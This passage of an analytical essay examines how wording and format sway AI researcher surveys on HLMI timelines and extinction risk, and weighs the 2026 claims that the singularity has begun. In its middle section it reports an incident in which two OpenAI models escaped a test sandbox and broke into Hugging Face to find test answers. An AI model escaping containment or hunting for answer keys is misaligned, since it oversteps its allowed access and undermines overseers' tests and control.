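| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Published versions differ slightly. The dates from the 2016 survey are 45 and 122 years after it, but the paper's abstract rounds the second figure to 120, and a later article gives 2136 instead of 2138. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after improving its data cleaning.

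Stating a forecast in years from now can also exaggerate how far opinion has moved. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote that the expected wait for HLMI had shortened by about eight years since 2016, but the passage of time accounted for six of those years. Between 2016 and 2024, the wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, while the predicted date moved 19 years earlier.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the largest change between waves. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date by 69 years.

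The choice of experts moved the date much less than the description did. The computer scientist Toby Walsh put an almost identical HLMI question to two other groups in 2017. According to Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 for their own 2016 respondents. These medians span eight years, far less than the 77 years between two parts of one sample that read different descriptions.

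The surveys are better evidence of how opinion has changed than of when machines will outperform people. The dates for tasks and for occupations both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and again in 2024. Grace and colleagues found both changes between 2022 and 2023 statistically significant among respondents who received the fixed-probabilities form. The two dates moved differently only between 2016 and 2022, when the date for occupations moved 26 years later and the date for tasks hardly changed, but only 97 people answered the occupation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

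### Why the dates are in the wrong order

A nurse's job consists of tasks such as taking blood, calming a frightened patient, deciding whom to see first and fitting all this into a working day. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the nurse's job and every other job too. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it could come earlier if some tasks aren't part of any occupation.

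The chance of full automation by any given year can't be lower than the chance of HLMI by that year. Yet in all four waves of the survey, respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI.

Different people answered the two questions, so this could happen without any respondent contradicting themselves. But random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if everyone had taken both definitions literally and reasoned consistently, the occupation group would have given the same dates as the task group or earlier ones. Chance is a poor explanation for gaps of more than fifty years in four waves, though it could reverse the order in one small sample.

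The instruction to ignore the advantages of being human excludes most of what might make a job more than its tasks, such as patients' wish for a nurse they can trust or hold responsible. The definition of full automation also refers to an occupation as a task, because it requires that machines "could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". Grace and colleagues write only that HLMI seems to imply full automation of labor or to suggest that it is close. Even on this more cautious reading, a gap of 69 years is hard to defend.

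### Testing the explanations

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from the 2023 wave. The table gives the medians. The first three rows come from the fixed-probabilities form and the rest from the fixed-years form.

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
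| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (labor) | 50% | 10% |

The gap appears before any statistical processing. The last row has two different periods because the organisers made a mistake in the first survey and kept it so that later surveys would be comparable. The mismatch makes little difference here, since the occupation group gave a much lower probability despite having ten more years.

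One possible cause is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents in the other group might have allowed for a war or an economic collapse. But this could explain only a small part of the gap. To reduce a 30 per cent chance within twenty years to 2 per cent, they would have to be about 93 per cent sure that disruption would prevent automation that would otherwise have happened.

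A more promising explanation is that the occupation group worked through examples first. They forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last and forecast that too. They gave a date for all occupations only after this, so they had just been thinking about a very hard case.

The 2016 answers are a partial test of whether thinking about occupations leads to a late date. It doesn't always, since respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053, all before the other group's date for HLMI. But forecasts for replacing AI researchers ranged from 80 years among people who had studied in Europe to 124 among those who had studied in North America. The other group expected machines to do *every* task, including all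 of AI research, in 45 years.

The two groups therefore already disagreed about a single occupation before they were asked about all of them. This suggests that people who read "every task" don't think of the hardest tasks unless someone reminds them. If so, the examples may have corrected a mistake, and the HLMI dates may be too early rather than the full automation dates too late.

But the occupation group was not fully consistent either. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected all occupations to be automatable in 104 years but AI research, which is one of those occupations, in 109. The group was small and the difference is slight.

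Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may associate physical work more with occupations than with tasks. The 2023 survey asked respondents which occupations were likely to be among the last automated, and their answers are evidence against this being the main cause. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Health care, which often involves skilled manual work, came third with 56, ahead of management and the arts.

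Respondents may also have forecast when employers would replace their workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The typical answers fit this explanation fairly well, since they put full automation 35 years after HLMI at the 10 per cent mark and 50 years after it at the other two, roughly as a long delay in adoption would. The forecasts for single occupations fit it less well. Replacing the world's truck drivers would take many years after the first good driverless truck, yet in 2016 respondents expected truck driving to be automatable within about eleven years. AI laboratories would probably adopt a machine researcher quickly, yet respondents gave a very late date for automating AI research. The phrase "full automation of labor" might still have led them to think about adoption.

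The word "task" could also have caused some of the gap. To a machine-learning researcher, a task is often something with a dataset and a score, such as translating sentences or labelling images, so "every task" may suggest a long list of tests, which is much less than everything a nurse does. Surveys have found that AI experts often don't know the vocabulary of debates about advanced AI. When Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. AI Impacts was therefore wise to define its events in everyday words, but respondents may interpret those words differently too.

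The data can't separate the effects of the examples, the meaning of "task" and thoughts of adoption, because everyone in the occupation group received the same series of questions. A new survey could separate the first two by asking each respondent about either tasks or occupations, with or without the examples, and giving everyone the same instruction about disruption. Dividing the 2,488 people who answered either question in 2023 among these four versions would give each version about 620 respondents. According to Portfolio, the organisers still said in their report on the 2024 wave that the reason for the gap was unclear.

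Grace and colleagues estimated the date a third way, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human-level performance since they began working in it, and extending that pace forward. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But machines can do every task only when the slowest area has reached that level, so the median area gives little support to the earlier date.

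### Years first or probabilities first

Asking respondents for a year rather than a probability also affects the forecast date, even though the event is the same. In the raw answers, a typical respondent asked for a year gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, while a typical respondent asked for the probability at twenty years said 30 per cent. After the organisers fitted and averaged the answers, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away for those asked for a year and 34 years away for those asked for a probability.

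Adamczewski found the same pattern for retail salespeople. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could replace salespeople by 2043 was 50 per cent. Among those who gave years, about 85 per cent thought the chance would reach 50 per cent by 2043.

This 17-year difference is bigger than the 13-year change in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. If the organisers had used only fixed years in one wave and only fixed probabilities in the next, the date could have changed that much without anyone changing their mind. They avoided this by giving each form to half the respondents in each wave. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was below the combined answer of 37 years in 2022, so the change in opinion doesn't depend on which form is more accurate.

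The effects of wording and format can add up. In 2023, the typical respondent who was asked when machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task answered 2043. Others in the same sample were asked how likely it was that machines could do every occupation by 2073, and their typical answer was 10 per cent.

#### From three answers to one curve

The organisers combine the two forms by averaging the curves that they fit to each respondent's three answers. Each curve is a gamma distribution, in which the probability that the event has happened within t years is

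F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) · ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1)·e^(−u) du

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over more or fewer years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A computer searches for the k and θ that best fit the curve to the three answers, by minimising the sum of the squared errors in probability.

A typical respondent gives HLMI a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving within 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 closely matches these answers, reaching the same chances at 4.9, 20 and 52.8 years.

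Gamma curves fit unusual answers less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98 per cent. He then tried more flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, and the overall result hardly changed, so the choice of curve matters much less than the choice of question.

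Averaging matters more because opinion on full automation is divided. Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents put the probability of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, while another put it near 100 per cent. If half of a group is sure that an event will happen by 2100 and the other half is sure it won't, the average probability is 50 per cent, although nobody in the group gave that answer. The date of 2116 partly reflects such a division, so it isn't the opinion of a typical researcher.

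His reconstruction of the averaged curves also shows how flat they become.

| Average probability | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 |

He gets 2110 as the 50% year for full automation, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The two curves are 30 percentage points apart in 2110 and about the same in 2051. That is a big disagreement, but it becomes a gap of several decades only because the occupation curve takes so long to rise from 20% to 50%.

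Adamczewski thinks the organisers should treat tasks and occupations as two ways to ask one question, and combine the answers. When he combines them, using medians instead of averages, he gets a 50% chance by 2073. He worries that readers will otherwise choose the date they prefer. Of the first twenty articles he found that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both.

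He is right that the usual headline leaves out half the evidence. He also points out that the organisers already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, even though the two produce different answers. But those two forms are about the same event. If respondents understood "every task" and "every occupation" as different events, 2073 is not a date for either. Readers would learn more from seeing both dates together.

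### Three questions about extinction

Wording had a smaller effect on forecasts of human extinction. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three questions about the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
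| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The narrower second question has a higher median than the first. Adding the time limit made little difference. Respondents may expect most of the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. Nobody answered both versions, so the data can't show which.

The median answer to a fourth question, about the overall effect of HLMI, was also a 5 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. All four results therefore support much the same conclusion, unlike the two dates for human-level performance.

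When the 2024 respondents answered the first question, the median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, according to Portfolio, while the average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The increase in the median is proportionally as large as an increase from 17 to 34 years.

Respondents also answer all three questions by typing a percentage into a blank space. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and co-authors in which changing the format changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them may be smaller, but the AI Impacts surveys haven't tested this.

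An open-ended question can give yet another impression. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still name something else, such as misinformation, as their main concern.

### Stricter, looser and conditional definitions

Newer forecasts differ at least as much in what they describe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

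The median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, where it counts as having arrived if most panellists would agree that it exists. If it does arrive by then, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The same experts expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80 per cent success. Their date for advanced AI could therefore be 2030 or 2050, depending on which achievement counts as advanced.

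The condition "if it arrives before 2100" matters because it leaves out every future in which AGI comes later or never. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 and an even chance, if it does, of arriving by 2050. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. The year by which they give AGI an overall chance of 50 per cent is therefore later, when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent.

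The next table shows how much later, assuming that the conditional probability after 2050 is spread evenly over the rest of the century.

| Chance of arrival before 2100 | Overall 50% year if the conditional median is 2050 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2050 |
| 80% | about 2062 |
| 60% | about 2083 |
| 50% | 2100 |
| Less than 50% | After 2100 or never |

Two people can thus give the same conditional date while one expects AGI this century and the other does not.

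The same condition, that the milestone arrives before 2100, would greatly change the AI Impacts dates. On Adamczewski's averaged curves, with straight lines drawn between the points, full automation of labor has about a 45 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. If only those futures count, its median year falls from 2110 to about 2056, and the median for HLMI falls from 2047 to about 2040. The gap between tasks and occupations shrinks from 63 years to about 16, even though the survey answers are the same, because the condition removes the long tail of late dates.

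The 2050 median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is therefore closer to the occupation forecasts than to the HLMI forecasts, once both are on the same basis. This comparison is rough because the panel's definition leaves out physical occupations, the surveys asked different people, and the AI Impacts answers I used are from 2023.

On Metaculus, a website where volunteers publish forecasts, the same community gives dates about four years apart for two definitions of general AI. In late July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a fairly easy conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old Atari game quickly. To count as the first general AI system, it has to pass a two-hour conversation test with hostile questioners,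 score highly on academic and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

Both events fall well short of HLMI. A system could meet every condition of the second question and still be unable to run a hospital ward. The weaker question also requires that the system have seen fewer than ten of the school exams in training, which could delay its date because developers train today's language models on much of the internet. A forecaster might believe that a weakly general system already exists in every important sense, yet not expect one to meet the exact terms for several years.

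Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI is already here. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22 per cent said that such a system exists, 24 per cent expected one within two years, and 19 per cent expected one in three to five years. The poll is small, but its results are compatible with a date of 2050 for the stricter event, because its definition covers "a wide range" of tasks rather than "every" occupation.

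## The 2026 claims that the singularity has begun

In 2026 the heads of several technology companies said that the singularity had begun or was close. Most did not define the term, and the critics who responded used it in at least six different senses.

### The announcements in order

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, made the first of these claims. In January he posted on X that the world had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*.

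Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was more careful. On 20 May, after Google's annual developer conference, he said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that he called current progress on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, a dress rehearsal. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), the lead essay in a Fortune magazine package, places the phrase on a Stanford University podcast, so Hassabis may have used it more than once. He was saying that the singularity is near, but the press has often listed him with people who say it has already begun.

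On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test. A day later Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances, including this incident.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast released on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." He added that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch without being serious. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that they were discussing superintelligent AI, which is the closest the coverage of his remark comes to defining the singularity.

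In August, Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January and that they had been running the company on that basis. They admitted the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". On 17 October, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told an audience of economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun that year.

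Press reports place Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, on both sides. Shivam counts him among the leaders who had used a version of the word "singularity", although the March remark Shivam cites is that AGI had effectively been achieved. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* lists Huang among the sceptics because he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". These opinions are consistent if he thinks AGI is a product and the singularity is a story about what follows.

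### Altman in 2025 and 2026

Altman had already written in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He did not define the singularity there either, but he fairly clearly meant a process in which a new ability amazes people, then becomes routine, and soon they expect it of every product. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

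Altman uses "event horizon" to mean something much closer to accelerating change than to Vinge's limit on prediction. He forecast systems with novel insights in 2026, robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and then a decade in which intelligence and energy become abundant while people still love their families and swim in lakes. A strict limit on prediction would rule out nearly all of these forecasts. In his account, several feedback loops drive the acceleration. Researchers use AI to do AI research faster, revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and robots may eventually build more robots and chip factories.

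Altman called the research loop "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said that it was different from an AI system updating its own code without people. Fortune (2025) reported this distinction at the time. The following summer, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) left it out and opened by saying that Altman believed AI had reached a threshold at which it can improve itself. The podcast quotes in the ABC News article don't mention self-improvement.

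The essay also compares progress to an exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This describes an exponential well, but it is true at every point on the curve, so someone in 2015 would have seen the same thing. To say that July 2026 is "the moment", Altman needs something to have changed, such as a feedback loop becoming strong enough to sustain itself, and he has not named any such change.

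Altman uses "singularity" for the years that lead up to superhuman machines, whereas in Good's and Vinge's accounts those machines set off the change. In 2025 he suggested that AI would surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030. In June 2026 he said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, twenty months after the podcast.

### Clark's definition and his evidence

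In the text of his lecture in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defined the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so drastically that people find it hard to keep up. Kahn attributes this definition to Vinge, but Clark presented it as a summary of what researchers and science-fiction authors had forecast. The lines Clark quoted from Vinge's 1993 essay describe a more demanding scenario, in which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and then creates even more intelligent entities on a shorter time scale.

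Clark's definition requires neither superhuman minds nor machines that design their successors. Millions of tireless machine researchers, each about as good as an ordinary scientist, could satisfy it. In the spring, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that people "might soon" be able to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. In October he said only that AI "is contributing to its own development". So he has not claimed that an intelligence explosion has begun.

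He said the evidence for the singularity, as he defined it, was convincing, but he also placed the general speed-up of science "in the coming years". His evidence therefore consists of early signs. Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did during the company's first four years. AI systems have proposed solutions to old mathematical problems, designed viruses and drug candidates, and operated laboratory equipment remotely.

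The figure for code is weaker evidence than it sounds, since Anthropic had measured no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. The best evidence for the claim comes from mathematics. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, covering more than 370 open problems. Mathematicians are struggling to keep up, and Kahn reports that they may need months or years to work through the proofs. But mathematicians need no laboratory, and a drug designed in a day still has to go through years of trials.

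Clark himself suggested a better test when he told the IMF that research productivity had fallen for half a century in most countries while the number of researchers grew. If AI is speeding up science as a whole, useful discoveries per researcher should start to rise in many fields at once, including those that depend on slow experiments.

The Collisons' evidence comes from business. Stripe told Fortune that new sign-ups had risen by 50 per cent in a year, its biggest increase ever, and that the number of companies formed through its incorporation service had more than doubled. The median new customer was also earning 50 per cent more than the median customer in the 2025 group had at the same stage. According to Kahn, a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of census data found 20 per cent more one-person firms than in 2025, but little growth in the number of larger ones. These figures are good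 evidence that AI tools help people start small businesses, but very little evidence of a turning point in history, because one year of fast growth could be followed by a slower one.

### What the critics meant

Business Insider asked several researchers and writers about Altman's remark, and Shivam and The Week report their answers. Stuart Russell said he did not think the threshold had been met, and he believed Altman did not think so either. He pointed to March 2028, Altman's date for AI to do a significant part of OpenAI's research. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". He had told Popular Science that he uses the term to mean the point when machines take over science and engineering and progress becomes too fast for people to follow.

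Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller who crosses the event horizon notices nothing but can no longer get back. He thought current systems showed the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from their work. He said using them was like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

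Ajay Agrawal, of the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they show comes from people. Only James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman. He thought the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI had already "slipped from our control".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, therefore tried several definitions himself:

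- An age of abundance has not arrived, and some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring people again.
- Technology has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch the systems off.
- People have not merged with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil expects.
- The future has not become impossible to foresee.
- No machine far surpasses people at everything, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. Marcus listed ten things that a system as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count AI could do at most two.

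Marcus's complaint was fair in July and still applies to Musk and Altman, but Clark has since answered it. Marcus also left out the meaning that best fits Altman's essay, accelerating change with people still in control. His test of Good's meaning is too broad, because a machine might fail most of a list of ten varied tasks and still start an intelligence explosion by being far better than any person at designing AI.

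### Disagreements about facts and about the word

The table lists each position and the evidence that could change it. Where someone gave no definition, their meaning is inferred from their other statements.

| Claim | What "singularity" means here | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: it is here | Not defined | None until he says what he means |
| Hassabis: it is close | Not defined, but later than today's AI agents | None until he says what he means |
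| Altman: it is here | A gradual period of accelerating progress that leads to superintelligence | Whether progress keeps speeding up from year to year |
| The Collisons: it began on 1 January | Not defined; a break in how businesses start and grow | Whether the growth lasts and spreads to the whole economy |
| Clark: it began this year | AI speeds up all of science until people struggle to keep up | Discoveries per researcher across many fields |
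| Russell: it is not here | AI does the research that improves AI | How much of that research still needs people |
| Yampolskiy: it is not here | Machines take over science and engineering | How much of all research still needs people |
| Bostrom: nobody may notice the crossing | A point of no return, linked to recursive self-improvement | Whether systems learn continually and speed up their own improvement |
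| Agrawal: AI wants nothing | Machines with purposes of their own | Behaviour that no goal set by people can explain |
| Barrat: it is here | People lose control of AI | Whether people can notice and stop what AI systems do |
| Marcus: it is not here | Any of five definitions | A different test for each |

Russell and Altman disagree mostly about what "singularity" means. Both accept that AI was not yet doing most of OpenAI's research in July 2026. Russell concludes from this that Altman can't believe his own announcement, but a simpler explanation is that Altman was using the word differently. Yampolskiy's objection to "rapid progress" is also about the word's meaning, at least when he directs it at Altman. Against Clark, the objection would be about facts, because Yampolskiy and Clark define the singularity very similarly. They would have to settle whether machines have begun to take over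 science or are still helping the people who do it.

Even if all of Agrawal's facts are right, an intelligence explosion could still be under way. Good's argument doesn't need a machine that wants to improve itself, because engineers can tell it to design a better one. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, set a similar condition when he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would involve AI "setting its own goals". AI setting its own goals would matter a great deal for safety, but it is a different event from the one Good described.

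Barrat and Altman both say that the singularity is here, but they agree on little else. Altman called it "hugely positive", and his essay describes people adapting to new tools. Barrat meant that people had lost control, which Jackson and Marcus dispute on factual grounds. Jackson pointed out that OpenAI was able to shut the models down, and Marcus pointed out that a person had started the test with the usual safeguards weakened. According to Shivam, Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions over several days, and the models established a foothold outside OpenAI's systems. Marcus seems too relaxed about control, because being able to shut models down helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. But people did stop this intrusion, so it doesn't come close to proving that they can't stop the next one.

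Bostrom's comparison explains how daily life could feel normal after the singularity, as Altman says it does. It also means that observing daily life can't refute the claim "we have crossed it", and couldn't have refuted the same claim had someone made it in 2016. His remark about continual learning is more useful because researchers can test for it.

Altman's meaning can be tested too. Shivam cites Forbes figures showing that the gaps between Anthropic's main model releases fell from 444 days to 186 and then to 73. Each gap was about two-fifths of the one before. If that had continued, the next gaps would have been 29, 12 and 5 days, and an infinite series of releases would have fitted into seven weeks, as in Solomonoff's argument. Instead, the average gap in 2026 has been about 60 days. Companies also decide what counts as a new model, so release dates are a poor measure of progress even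 while the gaps are shrinking.

### A survey date in the news

Journalists who covered Altman's remark turned to the AI Impacts surveys for expert opinion. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, published an article based partly on Forbes. Its summary describes experts as divided, with 2,778 specialists giving AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and others thinking that the singularity has not arrived yet. These opinions don't conflict, because someone who expects such machines in 2047 also thinks that they are not here yet.

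The 2047 figure is accurate, but it is the date for HLMI. By the same article's definition, the singularity comes after AGI and involves machines that improve themselves without limit, so 2047 is not a date for the singularity. The article's test for a classical singularity is sensible. AI would have to take over most of the research cycle, with people contributing less and less, and each generation would have to help build a much stronger successor in less time than the last. The survey's question about a feedback loop is much closer to this test than the question that produced the date.

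The 2047 date also cannot show that Altman is wrong. In the same combined forecast, HLMI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, so its arrival in 2026 would be surprising but was not ruled out. The respondents to the 2023 survey were also not judging the systems of 2026.

Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* substituted a different milestone, taking Altman to mean that the world had reached human-level AI, which Kurzweil predicted for 2029, rather than the singularity, which he predicted for 2045. The surveys do not support Live Science's statement that experts tend to agree that the technological singularity is coming. In 2022, only a third of the AI researchers who answered the question about the feedback argument thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct.

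Another misleading comparison appeared in the International Business Times, which set Altman's announcement beside a price on the betting market Polymarket, where traders gave OpenAI an 11 per cent chance of announcing AGI by the end of the year. The price does not show that traders thought Altman was almost certainly wrong, because they were betting on what OpenAI would announce, and Altman had never said that AGI must come before the singularity as he uses the word.

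### What a pooled list of forecasts hides

Many readers learn of these surveys through compilations. AIMultiple, a site that publishes technology research, reports several of them as forecasts of AGI. Its entry on the 2016 survey of 352 researchers gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2060. The organisers asked about HLMI instead, and they defined it more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did in their survey, which AIMultiple also lists.

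The medians of 2040 in the 2013 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey can't show whether any experts changed their minds, because the later survey described a harder event and went to different people. The average of the two dates, about 2050, is not a forecast of either event. Adding the 2016 survey's date for the automation of every occupation, 2138, moves the average to about 2080.

A single date for each survey also leaves out differences among the respondents. AIMultiple does report one of these differences. In 2016, researchers from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. This 44-year gap between people who answered the same question is twice the difference between the two surveys' medians.

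The most serious omission from a list of forecast years is the set of questions that come closest to an intelligence explosion, which respondents answered with probabilities instead of years. The questions about human-level machines remain, under a heading that many readers take to mean the singularity.

### Nobody has repeated the question by name

No poll in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a sample of AI researchers whether they expect "the singularity", or whether it has begun. Fortune's November package includes a collection of opinions, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), whose full title includes the phrase "views on the Singularity". It presents the views of six people, two on each of three questions: whether AI can share human values, whether people should merge with it, and whether it will become conscious. Some of the statements come from earlier blog posts and interviews.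 None of the six says whether the singularity has begun, and an intelligence explosion could happen regardless of the answers to the last two questions.

Business Insider did get answers about the singularity by name, but its journalists chose whom to ask, as IEEE Spectrum's editors had in 2008, so a count of those for and against would be as uninformative as it was then.

Thinkers360's *Will the AI singularity drive a new era of exponential, unpredictable change?* is the closest thing to a new poll. The network of business commentators asked a panel of its members to respond to one statement about the singularity, which it defined as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and drives a new era of change. With the words "exponential" and "unpredictable" in the title, this definition combines superintelligence, accelerating change and the prediction limit. Panellists who expect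 superhuman machines, but think they will transform the economy slowly and predictably, would have to reject the statement.
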